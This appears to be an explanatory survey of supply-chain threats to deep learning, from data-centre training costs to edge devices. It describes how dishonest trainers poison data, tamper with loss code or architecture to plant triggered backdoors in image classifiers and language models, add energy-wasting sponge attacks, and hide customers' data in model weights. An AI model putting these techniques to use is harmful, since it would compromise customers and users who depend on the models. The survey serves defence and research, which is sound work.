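# Supply-chain threats to deep learning, from outsourced training to edge devices

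## Why models are trained in data centres and run on small devices

A deep learning model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and computes an output, such as a label or the next word. In training, a computer finds the weights by working through examples. Running the trained model on new inputs is called inference. Training usually takes place in a data centre, often one that belongs to somebody else, while much inference takes place on edge devices: phones, cameras, vehicles, sensors and small computers that run a model where the data is produced.

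A model reaches a small device through a supply chain. The chain runs from the people who collect the training data to those who own the machines, and then through download sites, conversion programs, app builders and update servers. Anyone who controls one of these points may be able to carry out a supply-chain attack by altering or copying the model. The customer, meaning the organisation that orders the model and puts it into a product, sees only part of the chain. The chain exists because training takes far more computation than inference.

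### What training costs

Training repeats one step many times. The computer runs some examples through the network and scores how far the outputs are from the correct ones. It then works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter that score (the gradient), and shifts every weight slightly to improve the score. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task at each position is to predict the next token.

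Training usually updates a model's weights with Adam, an algorithm that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Training therefore stores four numbers per parameter: the weight, its gradient and the two averages. At 4 bytes each, that is 16 bytes per parameter, or 48 GB for a model with 3 billion parameters. A common variant with 16-bit weights and gradients needs the same total, because it also keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight.

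Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, estimated that these take 282 MB for each of the 36 blocks of layers in a model of this size. That is about 10 GB for a single example of 1,024 tokens, unless the computer discards most of the activations and recalculates them later.

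The arithmetic is a larger obstacle than the memory. On the way forward each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass costs twice as much, since it needs one such pair to carry the gradient to earlier layers and another to obtain the gradient of the weight itself. Training thus takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and a run over 10 trillion tokens takes

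6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³ operations.

Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, measured the peak speed of the neural processing unit (NPU) in a Xiaomi 15 phone, the part of the chip built for neural-network arithmetic. It reached about 16 trillion operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers and 8 trillion on 16-bit floating-point numbers. It is therefore generous to assume that a phone can sustain 10¹³ operations a second, and at that rate the training run would take about 570 years. A thousand data-centre processors that each sustain 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in ten days.

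Phones can do a little training. Geyko and colleagues trained a small add-on to a finished 3-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 17 Pro, at about 0.01 seconds per token. At that speed, training on 10 trillion tokens would take more than 3,000 years.

### What inference costs, and why it moves to the device

Inference needs the weights but not the gradients or running averages used in training. It takes about 2 operations per parameter, so our model needs about 6 × 10⁹ operations to produce a token, which take well under a thousandth of a second at the phone's assumed speed. After training, the weights take 16 or 32 bits each at full precision. Quantization rounds them to a few bits, and at 2 bits each the whole model fits in 0.75 GB, a sixty-fourth of the memory training required.

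Developers have several reasons to run a model on a phone even when it could run on a server. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones. Responses are not delayed by a network, which matters for interactive applications and even more for vehicles. Private inputs can stay on the device, and the model works without a connection. The developer's server bill also does not grow with every query, because the model uses the user's own processor and battery. This last advantage partly shifts energy use to the user. Nguyen and colleagues, in a study that Ehsani and colleagues review, found that in most cases a phone uses less energy to fetch generated text from a server than to generate it.

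Memory is the first limit on what a small device can run. The iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB, but Geyko and colleagues found that its operating system shuts down any app that uses much more than 6 GB. A 3-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights would take up all 6 GB. On a Galaxy S25 Ultra, Ehsani and colleagues ran 4-bit models of up to 9 billion parameters, but judged those above roughly 3 billion too slow for live conversation. In their preliminary trials, the models did not run reliably on cheaper phones. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola support 4-bit models of up to about 4 billion parameters.

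Output speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from main memory to the processor. For each new token, the phone must fetch essentially all the weights again, and it does very little with each. Cai and colleagues measured 57 to 60 GB a second for the Xiaomi 15's ordinary processor and its graphics processor. Three billion weights at 4 bits fill 1.5 GB, so the phone can generate at most about 40 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic. Their best run with Llama 3.2-3B, a Meta model of this size, reached 27 tokens a second. The same phone processed the user's prompt at 656 tokens a second, because it can process all the tokens of a prompt together and so fetch each weight once for many tokens. Halving the bits per weight roughly doubles the limit on output speed, so developers have a second reason to quantize even when the model already fits in memory.

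Battery and heat also limit small devices. On the Galaxy, one short summary from a 9-billion-parameter model used more than 300 joules, against about 50 for a half-billion-parameter model. An iPhone 17 Pro's battery holds 55,600 joules, enough for fewer than 200 such summaries from the larger model. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026), an iPhone 16 Pro generated the same long essay twenty times in succession with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its output fell from 40.5 tokens a second to 23.7 as it heated up. A Galaxy S24 Ultra started slower but lost less speed, settling near 10 tokens a second. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, ran steadily at 6.9 with an add-on AI chip while drawing less than 2 watts.

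Because of these limits, a model trained in a data centre must be converted before it runs on a device. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quant.npu* that phone NPUs work best with whole numbers whose scales are fixed before the model ships, whereas most quantization methods recompute some scales as the model runs. Switching one 1.7-billion-parameter model from recomputed to fixed scales reduced its accuracy by 15.6 per cent.

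Accidents between the data centre and the device can be far worse. In tests by Cai and colleagues, two of five models produced near-gibberish on a phone's NPU under one popular program, llama.cpp, though the same quantized weights worked normally on the phone's other processors. The researchers traced the failure to a faulty memory read. Anyone who had tested those models only on the ordinary processor would have missed it. Testing only the file that left the data centre would likewise miss deliberate changes made later, because the device runs something different.

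### Apple's models as an example of the route

Apple's language models are an example of the route from data centre to device, and Apple has published enough about them to show the whole sequence. Nothing published suggests that anyone attacked them.

The technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Apple, 2025) describes a model of roughly 3 billion parameters for phones, tablets and laptops, and a larger one for servers. Apple trained the small model on about 14 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 2.5 × 10²³ operations, which would take the phone imagined above 800 years. Apple then retrained the model on the last tenth of those tokens to imitate the outputs of a larger model, a technique called distillation. Further stages added images, worked demonstrations and training on human preferences.

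To reach 2 bits per weight, Apple ran a shortened version of the training that simulated the rounding, so that the weights settled on values that still work once rounded. One large table, which turns tokens into numbers, kept 4 bits per entry. Quality still suffered, so Apple trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that run alongside the compressed ones and repair some of the loss. The model on the device has therefore undergone a good deal of work since the main training run, and somebody could change it at each step.

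The third generation, which Apple announced in June 2026, includes two models for devices. AFM 3 Core again has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, far too many for a phone's working memory, so the device keeps them in flash storage and loads between 1 and 4 billion at a time. Flash is too slow to load a new selection for every token, so the device makes one for each prompt and updates it only occasionally. Apple did the main training on cloud TPUs, processors that Google designs and rents out, then compressed the models and optimised them for its own chips. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) reported that by October 2026 Core Advanced was on every Mac able to run Apple's AI features.

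Apple says the models were custom-built in collaboration with Google, which also contributed processors. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, a newsletter article, adds that they were distilled from unnamed models in Google's Gemini family. So even a company that designs its own chips, phones and operating systems depends on another firm for the most expensive stage.

Language models are also a small share of the models on a phone. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) reports 320 model files on a single device running iOS 26.1. Thirty-two belonged to voice services and 27 to search ranking, and others managed power, recognised text or filtered text messages. An attacker who wants certain messages to get past a filter would target the filtering model rather than the chatbot.

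### Four ways to outsource training

Outsourced training means having another party compute a model's weights, or computing them on another party's machines. The term covers four arrangements, which expose the customer to different people.

When a customer rents machines, its own engineers choose the data, write the training code and start the job. The provider controls the hardware, the software underneath the job and the staff who maintain both. A dishonest provider, or an intruder in its systems, could read the data or interfere with the run. But the customer knows what the code should have done and could in principle repeat part of the run elsewhere. Apple's use of cloud TPUs looks like this arrangement.

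A managed training service also handles the training code. The customer uploads examples, picks a few settings and receives either a model file or only an address for sending queries. Many methods for examining a suspicious model require white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and structure, which a customer with only an address does not have.

A contractor works from a specification. It may gather the data, design the network and choose the machines, and it delivers a checkpoint, the saved file of the weights. No other arrangement gives so many decisions to one outside party that the customer has hired. The customer keeps the acceptance test, but a contractor that knows how the test works can prepare for it.

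The cheapest option is to download a model that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a new task. Customers download these models from public sites called model hubs, the best known of which is Hugging Face. The expensive part of the training is finished before the customer downloads the model, and the people who did it have no obligations to the customer. The customer controls only the last few thousand training steps and inherits whatever the earlier steps left in the weights.

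Real projects combine these arrangements. A contractor may download a model, fine-tune it on rented machines and deliver the result without telling the customer about either step. The customer is then trusting the company that supplied the model and the one that owns the machines, as well as the contractor.

### What an attacker on the route could want

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker knows, controls and wants, and a security claim means little without one. The contractor might know the task and the acceptance test, control the data and the code, and want a model that passes the test and later fails on demand. The owner of rented machines might be able to read the memory and want the customer's data, but would rather not alter the model. A defence against one of these attackers may do nothing about the other.

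A backdoor is hidden behaviour that lets a model pass its tests but fail under a condition the attacker chose. This condition, called the trigger, is usually a pattern in the input. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) gives the standard example from the 2017 BadNets experiments, in which a road-sign classifier labels ordinary stop signs correctly but labels a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. One way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants.

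Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Suppose a sign classifier labels 950 of 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly, and outputs the attacker's answer for 990 of another 1,000 photographs that carry the yellow square. Its clean accuracy is 95 per cent and its attack success rate is 99 per cent. A customer with a normal test set can measure only the clean accuracy, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. If a model without the backdoor would also have scored 95 per cent, the customer cannot detect the backdoor from this test.

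Besides planting a backdoor, an attacker may want to steal the training data or the finished weights, make the model generally worse or slower, or use the model file to put ordinary malware on the customer's machines. Smith and Ingram point out that intruders with access to a system can often reach its AI component more easily than the mathematical attacks in the academic literature suggest.

In late 2022, a supply-chain attack on PyTorch, a widely used training library, involved no model. Somebody uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software, under the name of a component that test versions of PyTorch depended on. The standard installer gave the public index priority, so developers who updated to a test version installed the malicious package, which collected user names, settings and files from their machines and sent them out.

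They advise customers to verify checksums or digital signatures, scan downloaded models and test them in isolation before using them. A signature proves that the publisher released the file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not protect against a publisher who is dishonest or who unknowingly passed on a bad model.

The table covers a model's whole route. During compilation, a program called a deep learning compiler turns the quantized model into fast code for one kind of chip. Packaging puts the result into an app or a device's system software. The last column describes common practice, which varies a good deal, for example between a car maker and a two-person app company.

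| Stage | Who controls it | What an attacker there could change or steal | What the customer usually checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | The customer, data suppliers, authors of open-source libraries | Poison the data; slip malicious code into a library; copy private records | A sample of the labels; known flaws in software packages |
| Training | Cloud provider, managed service or contractor | Plant a backdoor; do less training than the customer paid for; copy data or weights | Clean accuracy on a test set; logs and invoices |
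| Hub | The uploader and the site's operator | Publish a backdoored model; hide malicious code in the file; imitate a trusted publisher's name | Publisher's name, popularity and licence; sometimes a checksum or malware scan |
| Fine-tuning | The customer or a contractor | Poison the smaller dataset; count on an inherited backdoor to survive | Accuracy on the new task |
| Quantization | The customer's engineers with outside tools, or a stranger who uploads ready-made small versions | Prepare weights that turn harmful only after rounding; tamper with the tool | File size, speed and loss of accuracy |
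| Compilation | Chip maker or open-source compiler project | Tamper with the compiler; prepare a model that changes behaviour when compiled | Speed; similar outputs on a few inputs |
| Packaging | App developer or device maker | Swap the model file before signing; steal signing keys | Signature on the whole app or system image |
| Device | The device's owner, the operating-system maker, anyone with physical access or malicious software on it | Alter weights in storage or memory; copy the model | Integrity of the operating system; seldom the weights in use |
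| Updates | The developer's update server and delivery network | Replace the model with an altered or outdated one | Signature on the update; seldom a repeat of the original tests |

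## What a dishonest trainer can plant in a model

Customers usually judge a trained model by its accuracy on examples that the trainer has not seen. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a trainer can pass this test and still deliver a model that gives wrong outputs on inputs the trainer chooses.

In this threat model, the customer designs the network's architecture, which is the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect. The trainer receives the architecture and the training data, and returns the weights. The customer keeps a private validation set of labelled examples and accepts any weights that reach a target accuracy on it. The target may come from experience, a simpler model trained in-house, or the contract. During training, the trainer may add examples, change labels and settings, or write weights by hand, but it cannot alter the architecture or see the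 validation set.

Let F(w, x) be the label that the network gives to input x when its weights are w. Call the honest weights w\*, the delivered weights w′, the validation set V and the target accuracy a. Let P(x) be 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let t(x) be the label the attacker wants. The attacker then has two goals:

accuracy of F(w′, ·) on V ≥ a

F(w′, x) = t(x) ≠ F(w\*, x) whenever P(x) = 1

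The acceptance test covers only the first goal, since ordinary validation images do not contain the trigger. Even if 3 of 10,000 happened to contain it, accuracy would fall by at most 0.03 percentage points, which a customer could easily attribute to chance. Collecting more ordinary validation images does not help.

A backdoor is less obviously possible when the attacker can't change the network's architecture. An attacker who could change it might add a second network that detects only the trigger, and a switch that overrides the normal output. Gu and colleagues had to make a standard network do all this through its weights alone. They poisoned the training data by copying some of the images, adding the trigger to the copies and giving them false labels, then trained the network on the full set, copies included. The network can fit both the originals and the copies only by learning to recognise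 the trigger.

### Handwritten digits and stop signs

Gu and colleagues first attacked a small network that read handwritten digits with 99.5 per cent accuracy. The trigger, a single bright pixel in a corner of the image, was meant to make the network misread one chosen digit as another. Across all 90 possible pairs, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases fell. The attack failed on at most 0.09 per cent of triggered images. In a harder version, the trigger had to make the network read every digit as the next one up, which required it to recognise the digit correctly before giving the wrong answer. This worked on more than 99 per cent of triggered images, and the average error on clean images was 0.48 per cent, compared with 0.50 per cent for the honestly trained network.

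The next attack targeted a system that finds US traffic signs in photographs from a car and classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The triggers were three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Model | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
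| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Some damage does not show in the averages. The model with the bomb trigger lost 12 points on clean speed-limit signs, so a customer who set a target for each class might have rejected it. The flower model would have been much harder to reject.

For a physical test, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This shows that a physical object can trigger the backdoor, though one photograph is little evidence of how well the attack would work at night or from a moving car. The backdoor also partly survived when the researchers retrained the network for Swedish signs.

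### Attackers who control only some of the data

The trainer in *BadNets* controls the whole training process. A company that supplies text or labels images controls much less, and researchers long measured such an attacker's strength by the percentage of the data it could poison. This made poisoning large language models (LLMs) look impractical, because even 0.1 per cent of 10 trillion tokens is 10 billion tokens.

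In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, and was intended to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

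The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens that would be equally plausible at each point in a text. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken output, and the rise in the poisoned models exceeded 200.

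The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens, so spot checks would almost certainly miss them. They averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the rest of the training text were split into documents of that length, there would be about 155 million documents in total, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of coming across at least one poisoned document.

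The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

However, these backdoors were simple, and a more complicated behaviour may need more examples. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the initial training survive the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

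Some backdoors have little effect until somebody adds clean data to the training set, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). In their simplest experiment, they put a white patch on 500 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the model classified only 9.8 per cent of patched images of those four digits as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent.

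Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In a simplified version, an image's score for the label 7 is u if it has the shape of a low digit, plus v if it has the patch. The poisoned images require only that u + v = 1, so the network can put most of the weight on the shape and largely ignore the patch. The clean low digits have the same shapes but are not labelled 7, so u must be 0 and v must be 1, which makes the network rely on the patch.

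Language models behaved similarly. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. These poisoned lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 clean lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without the clean ones produced German answers at most 4 per cent of the time.

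A customer could receive a batch of data from a contractor, test it on a model, find nothing wrong, and create the backdoor later by combining the batch with its own clean data. The attack requires enough poisoned examples with a distinguishing trigger, and it works best when the clean examples closely resemble the poisoned ones. The number lists also depend on the customer training the same model that wrote them, but an attacker can easily arrange this if the customer starts from a popular open model. All the models tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The effect was weaker for a harmful trait, where adding clean data raised the share of misaligned answers under the trigger from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent.

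These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues. The German backdoor faded while the model trained on clean text after the poisoning had ended, whereas Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned examples together. In their fine-tuning tests, Souly and colleagues also paired every poisoned example with a harmful question that lacked the trigger and received a refusal, so their data already contained the helpful contrast.

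### Attackers who control the order, the code or the architecture

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without adding or altering any training examples. Each training step follows the average gradient of a small batch, so an attacker who chooses what goes into each batch can look for genuine examples whose average gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch. The weights then move almost as they would under poisoning. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes a backdoor planted with 80 such batches. With batches of 32 images and a trigger resembling a flag, the effect was comparable to that of poisoned data. The attacker needed access to the model during training to calculate the gradients. Inspecting the dataset cannot reveal this attack, because every image and label is genuine. The customer would need a record of the batches and some way to check that they were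 chosen at random.

Training code gives an attacker more freedom. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, considered somebody who can change only the part of a software library that calculates the loss, the score of how wrong the model's outputs are. This attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. The malicious code makes triggered copies of the examples as they pass through, and returns a combined score:

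loss = α₀ × ordinary loss + α₁ × backdoor loss

Choosing α₀ and α₁ in advance is difficult. If α₁ is too small, the model does not learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its real task. The code therefore chooses them during training. It calculates the gradients g₀ and g₁ of the two losses and finds the non-negative α₀ and α₁, adding up to 1, that minimize the length of α₀g₀ + α₁g₁. A small step against this combined gradient reduces both losses whenever such a step exists. A third loss term can train the model to evade particular backdoor detectors.

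On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the attacked model had the same 65.3 per cent accuracy as an honestly trained one and labelled 99 per cent of images containing the trigger "hen". Another model counted the faces in a photograph, but changing one pixel made it identify four particular people instead, with 62 per cent accuracy. The attack lowered its counting accuracy only from 87.3 to 86.9 per cent. A model that judged film reviews learned to rate any review mentioning the director Ed Wood as positive. The attacker would not need to alter the input in that case, because other people would write reviews that mention him.

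The extra calculations take time and memory, but a customer would notice only if it knew how much the run should have used. The attacker can reduce the overhead by tampering with only a tenth of the batches, or by waiting until training is nearly complete. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov regarded code review as the main defence. The automatic tests in the popular libraries they examined checked the dimensions of the loss but not its value.

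A customer can remove all these backdoors by discarding the weights and retraining with clean data and code, unless the backdoor is in the architecture. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added a connection from the input image directly to a late layer of the network. Along this connection they put a detector built from fixed arithmetic, with no weights for training to change. It multiplies a number that is large near white pixels by one that is large near black pixels. The product is close to zero in most of an ordinary image, but where a small black-and-white checkerboard appears, it is large enough to swamp the signals from the rest of the network.

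On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, their best backdoored model scored 80.2 per cent on clean images and 10.0 per cent on triggered ones, no better than guessing. The researchers then erased the weights and retrained the network to recognise celebrities. The retrained network labelled every face as Will Smith when the checkerboard trigger was in the corner of the image, whereas backdoors stored in the weights did not survive retraining.

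The attacker could not have chosen the label Will Smith, because the new weights determine which label the swamped network gives. The design also needs an unusual path from input to output. Anyone reading the model's definition could find that path, though it would be harder to spot in the irregular networks that automatic design programs produce. The attack is possible even when the customer specifies the architecture, as in *BadNets*, because many developers copy the definition from somebody else's public code. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes later versions that leak or change the answers given to other users whose requests a server processes in the same batch. There is less opportunity for this on a phone that serves one person.

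| What the attacker controls | What researchers achieved | What limits the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the data | Gibberish on demand from 250 documents, in models of up to 13 billion parameters | Later clean training may weaken it; complex behaviour is untested |
| The order of the data | A backdoor from genuine examples alone | Needs access to the model during training |
| The training code | A hidden second task, without seeing the data or the model | Careful code review can find it |
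| The architecture | Failure on demand that survives complete retraining | The attacker cannot choose the wrong answer; the path is visible in the model's definition |
| Everything | Any of these, with repeated attempts until the model passes | The customer's own tests |

A trainer with full control can also train many models and keep the best. Bober-Irizar and colleagues did this with 50 models for each kind of attack. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model, no efficient test can find a well-made backdoor.

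### Attacks that waste energy and time

A trainer can also make a model use more energy while keeping its answers correct. The extra energy use matters most on a device with a small battery, and the customer's accuracy test does not measure it.

One method exploits a shortcut in the hardware. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative intermediate results with zero. Multiplying by zero contributes nothing, so some chips skip the operation. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, trained networks to produce as few zeros as possible. On some of the training examples, the attacker subtracts a reward from the usual loss:

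loss = ordinary loss − λ × Σ φ² / (φ² + σ)

Here φ is one intermediate result and σ is a tiny constant. Each term is 0 when φ is zero and close to 1 otherwise, so the sum approximately counts the results that the chip cannot skip. The number λ sets the strength of the attack. The attack affects every input and needs no trigger. In simulations of a specialised chip, it almost eliminated the savings from skipping zeros.

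The results on real phones are less certain. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, ran honest and poisoned versions of MobileNetV3, a small image classifier, on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 processor. For the same work, the honest model used 16 per cent of the battery and the most strongly poisoned one used 21 per cent, almost a third more.

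The effect looks much smaller in their power readings. After the first ten passes through the test images, average power was 6.3 watts for the honest model and 7.1 watts for the poisoned one, but the poisoned model finished about 9 per cent sooner. Multiplying power by time gives roughly 14.1 and 14.4 kilojoules, a difference of 2 per cent. With the older MobileNetV2, battery use rose from 16 to 20 per cent, but the power readings did not rise. On a phone with an older Snapdragon 845, the researchers could not establish a clear effect. A phone's battery percentage is a coarse measure, so the true increase in energy use could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a third.

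A dishonest trainer can also make the attack depend on a trigger. Some networks for small devices have several exits. After each block of layers, a small classifier predicts a label, and the computation stops if its confidence is high enough. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks*, trained the early classifiers to spread their confidence evenly over all labels when the trigger was present, so that the computation continued. Clean images still exited early. The attack made the networks more than three times less efficient on triggered inputs. On a Samsung Galaxy S9+, triggered images drained the battery visibly faster than clean ones.

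An attacker has less to exploit in ordinary networks without early exits. In *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues used a trigger that reduces the number of zeros the hardware can skip. On a simulated chip, clean images used 86.3 per cent of the energy needed without skipping and triggered images used 87.3 per cent, a difference too small for a user to notice.

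Language models that reason in writing before they answer are probably a better target, because each additional token takes time and energy. *BadReasoner* (2025) describes poisoned training data that makes such a model reason at great length when the input contains a trigger, and a stronger trigger produces more text. *BadThink* (2025) does this through fine-tuning, and can make the model either repeat its reasoning in a loop or pad it with more natural-sounding text. Cai and colleagues measured 27 tokens a second on a phone. At that speed, 300 tokens of reasoning take 11 seconds, and 3,000 take almost two minutes. Because *BadReasoner* targets the length of the reasoning and not the final answer, a test that scores only answers would not detect it.

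*Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists six energy attacks at the training stage, four of which require full control of the training. One of the other two makes training slower and more expensive, which would benefit a provider that charges by the hour.

A customer can look for constant waste by measuring energy and delay on the actual device, but needs an honestly trained model of the same design for comparison. Tests on a data-centre processor may not reveal the waste, since the attack depends on shortcuts in the device's chip. If the waste occurs only with a trigger, the customer faces the same difficulty as with any other backdoor.

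### Who the dishonest trainer could be

A contractor that delivers a finished checkpoint has the most control, but it signs the contract and would be the first suspect. An employee of the contractor, the cloud provider or the customer can hide more easily. This person needs only permission to change shared code to carry out the attack that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe. An intruder who steals an employee's password can do the same. Whoever made the malicious PyTorch package of 2022 could also have altered training code on developers' machines.

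People who write or label examples have less access, but they may need to poison only a few hundred. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who collect fine-tuning data, and note that researchers have paid little attention to how practical this would be. A cloud provider could interfere with any job on its machines. The company would risk its whole business by attacking one customer, but a rogue employee would have less to lose.

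At least one insider is publicly known to have tampered with training. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of models in a research project. The company said the interference did not affect its commercial products, and it did not report a backdoor.

In the experiments above, researchers planted backdoors in their own models. The results are good evidence that a dishonest trainer could succeed, but they do not show how often anyone has tried. Few victims would be able to report an attack, because a backdoored model works normally until somebody uses the trigger, and even then a single misread sign looks like an ordinary mistake.

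## How outsourced training can leak the customer's data

A dishonest trainer may want the customer's data rather than control over the model. Companies train models on medical records, private messages and internal documents, which often contain details that nobody meant to include. In 2024 South Korea's privacy regulator found national ID and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*.

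Outsourced training can leak a customer's data in three ways. The operator of the machines can read the data directly. Training code from an outside supplier can hide it in the model's weights. If the customer fine-tunes a downloaded base model that has been tampered with, the model can memorise the data in a form that the model's author knows how to extract.

### Reading the data on the machine

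A contractor or managed training service receives the data as part of the job and can copy it. Customers usually encrypt data on disks and network links, so a company that only rents out machines generally has to copy it from memory. The training examples are readable there during the run because an ordinary processor computes on unencrypted numbers, and anyone who controls the software that the job runs on can copy them.

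This theft does not change the model, so no test of the model can reveal it. The customer can rent processors with a trusted execution environment, which shields memory from the machine's owner, or remove names and numbers from the data before uploading it. However, *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites research in which attackers accurately reconstructed the removed details from the surrounding text.

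### Hiding the data in the weights

If a customer runs somebody else's training code, the finished model can carry the customer's data out, even when the operator is honest and the machine has no outside connection. The code can read all the data, and although it cannot send the data anywhere, it can store it in the model, which does leave the machine. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) demonstrated this attack. The paper assumes that the customer checks only the model's accuracy, and that the attacker writes the code, never sees the run, and later obtains either the weights or just the model's answers.

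The simplest place to hide the customer's data is in the low-order bits of the weights. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, eight for its rough size and 23 for its exact value. Overwriting the lowest 18 changes a weight by at most 2⁻⁵, or about 3 per cent. Using one bit in each of 10 million weights stores 1.25 MB, or about 200,000 words of plain English, and using 18 bits in each stores 22.5 MB.

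In the experiments, the code trained a model normally, then compressed and encrypted part of the training data and wrote it into spare bits of the model's weights. A model that sorted newsgroup messages by topic had 2.6 million weights with 22 spare bits in each. These held about 7 MB, enough for 70 per cent of the training text after compression. Accuracy changed by at most 0.11 percentage points, and the attacker could recover the text exactly.

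A second method hides the data during training, by adding a term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss − λ × |correlation between the weights and the secret values|

If the secret values are pixel brightnesses, the weights become a rough copy of the training pictures. The attacker maps the smallest weight to black, the largest to white and the rest to greys. A variant encodes bits in only the signs of the weights, positive for 1 and negative for 0.

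These methods require access to the model's weights. If the attacker can see only the model's outputs, the code instead adds meaningless images to the training set. It generates them from a formula the attacker knows and gives them labels that encode the private data. The network memorises these labels while learning its real task. The attacker later regenerates the images, submits them to the model and reads the data from the predicted labels.

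Song and colleagues leaked training faces through a classifier that judged whether a face was male or female. Each answer revealed one bit, so a face of 50 × 50 pixels, at 4 bits per pixel, took 10,000 synthetic images. With 170,000 synthetic images, the attacker recovered 17 recognisable faces, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 97.4 to 96.9 per cent. The added images made the training set four times as large, so training took much longer.

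The table compares the methods on one image classifier, which has 460,000 weights and scored 92.89 per cent when trained honestly. The last column is inferred from how each method works, because Song and colleagues left compression to later research.

| Hiding place | Amount hidden | Loss of accuracy | After rounding to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 18 bits of each weight | 1 MB, without errors | 0.14 points | Nothing survives |
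| Correlation with the weights | 455 pictures, with an average error of 30 out of 255 grey levels | 1.80 points | Probably survives, slightly coarser |
| Signs of the weights | 56 pictures, average error 3.5 | 0.58 points | Survives in part |
| Labels of synthetic inputs | 50 pictures, average error 8 | 1.41 points | Probably survives if the model still gives the same labels |

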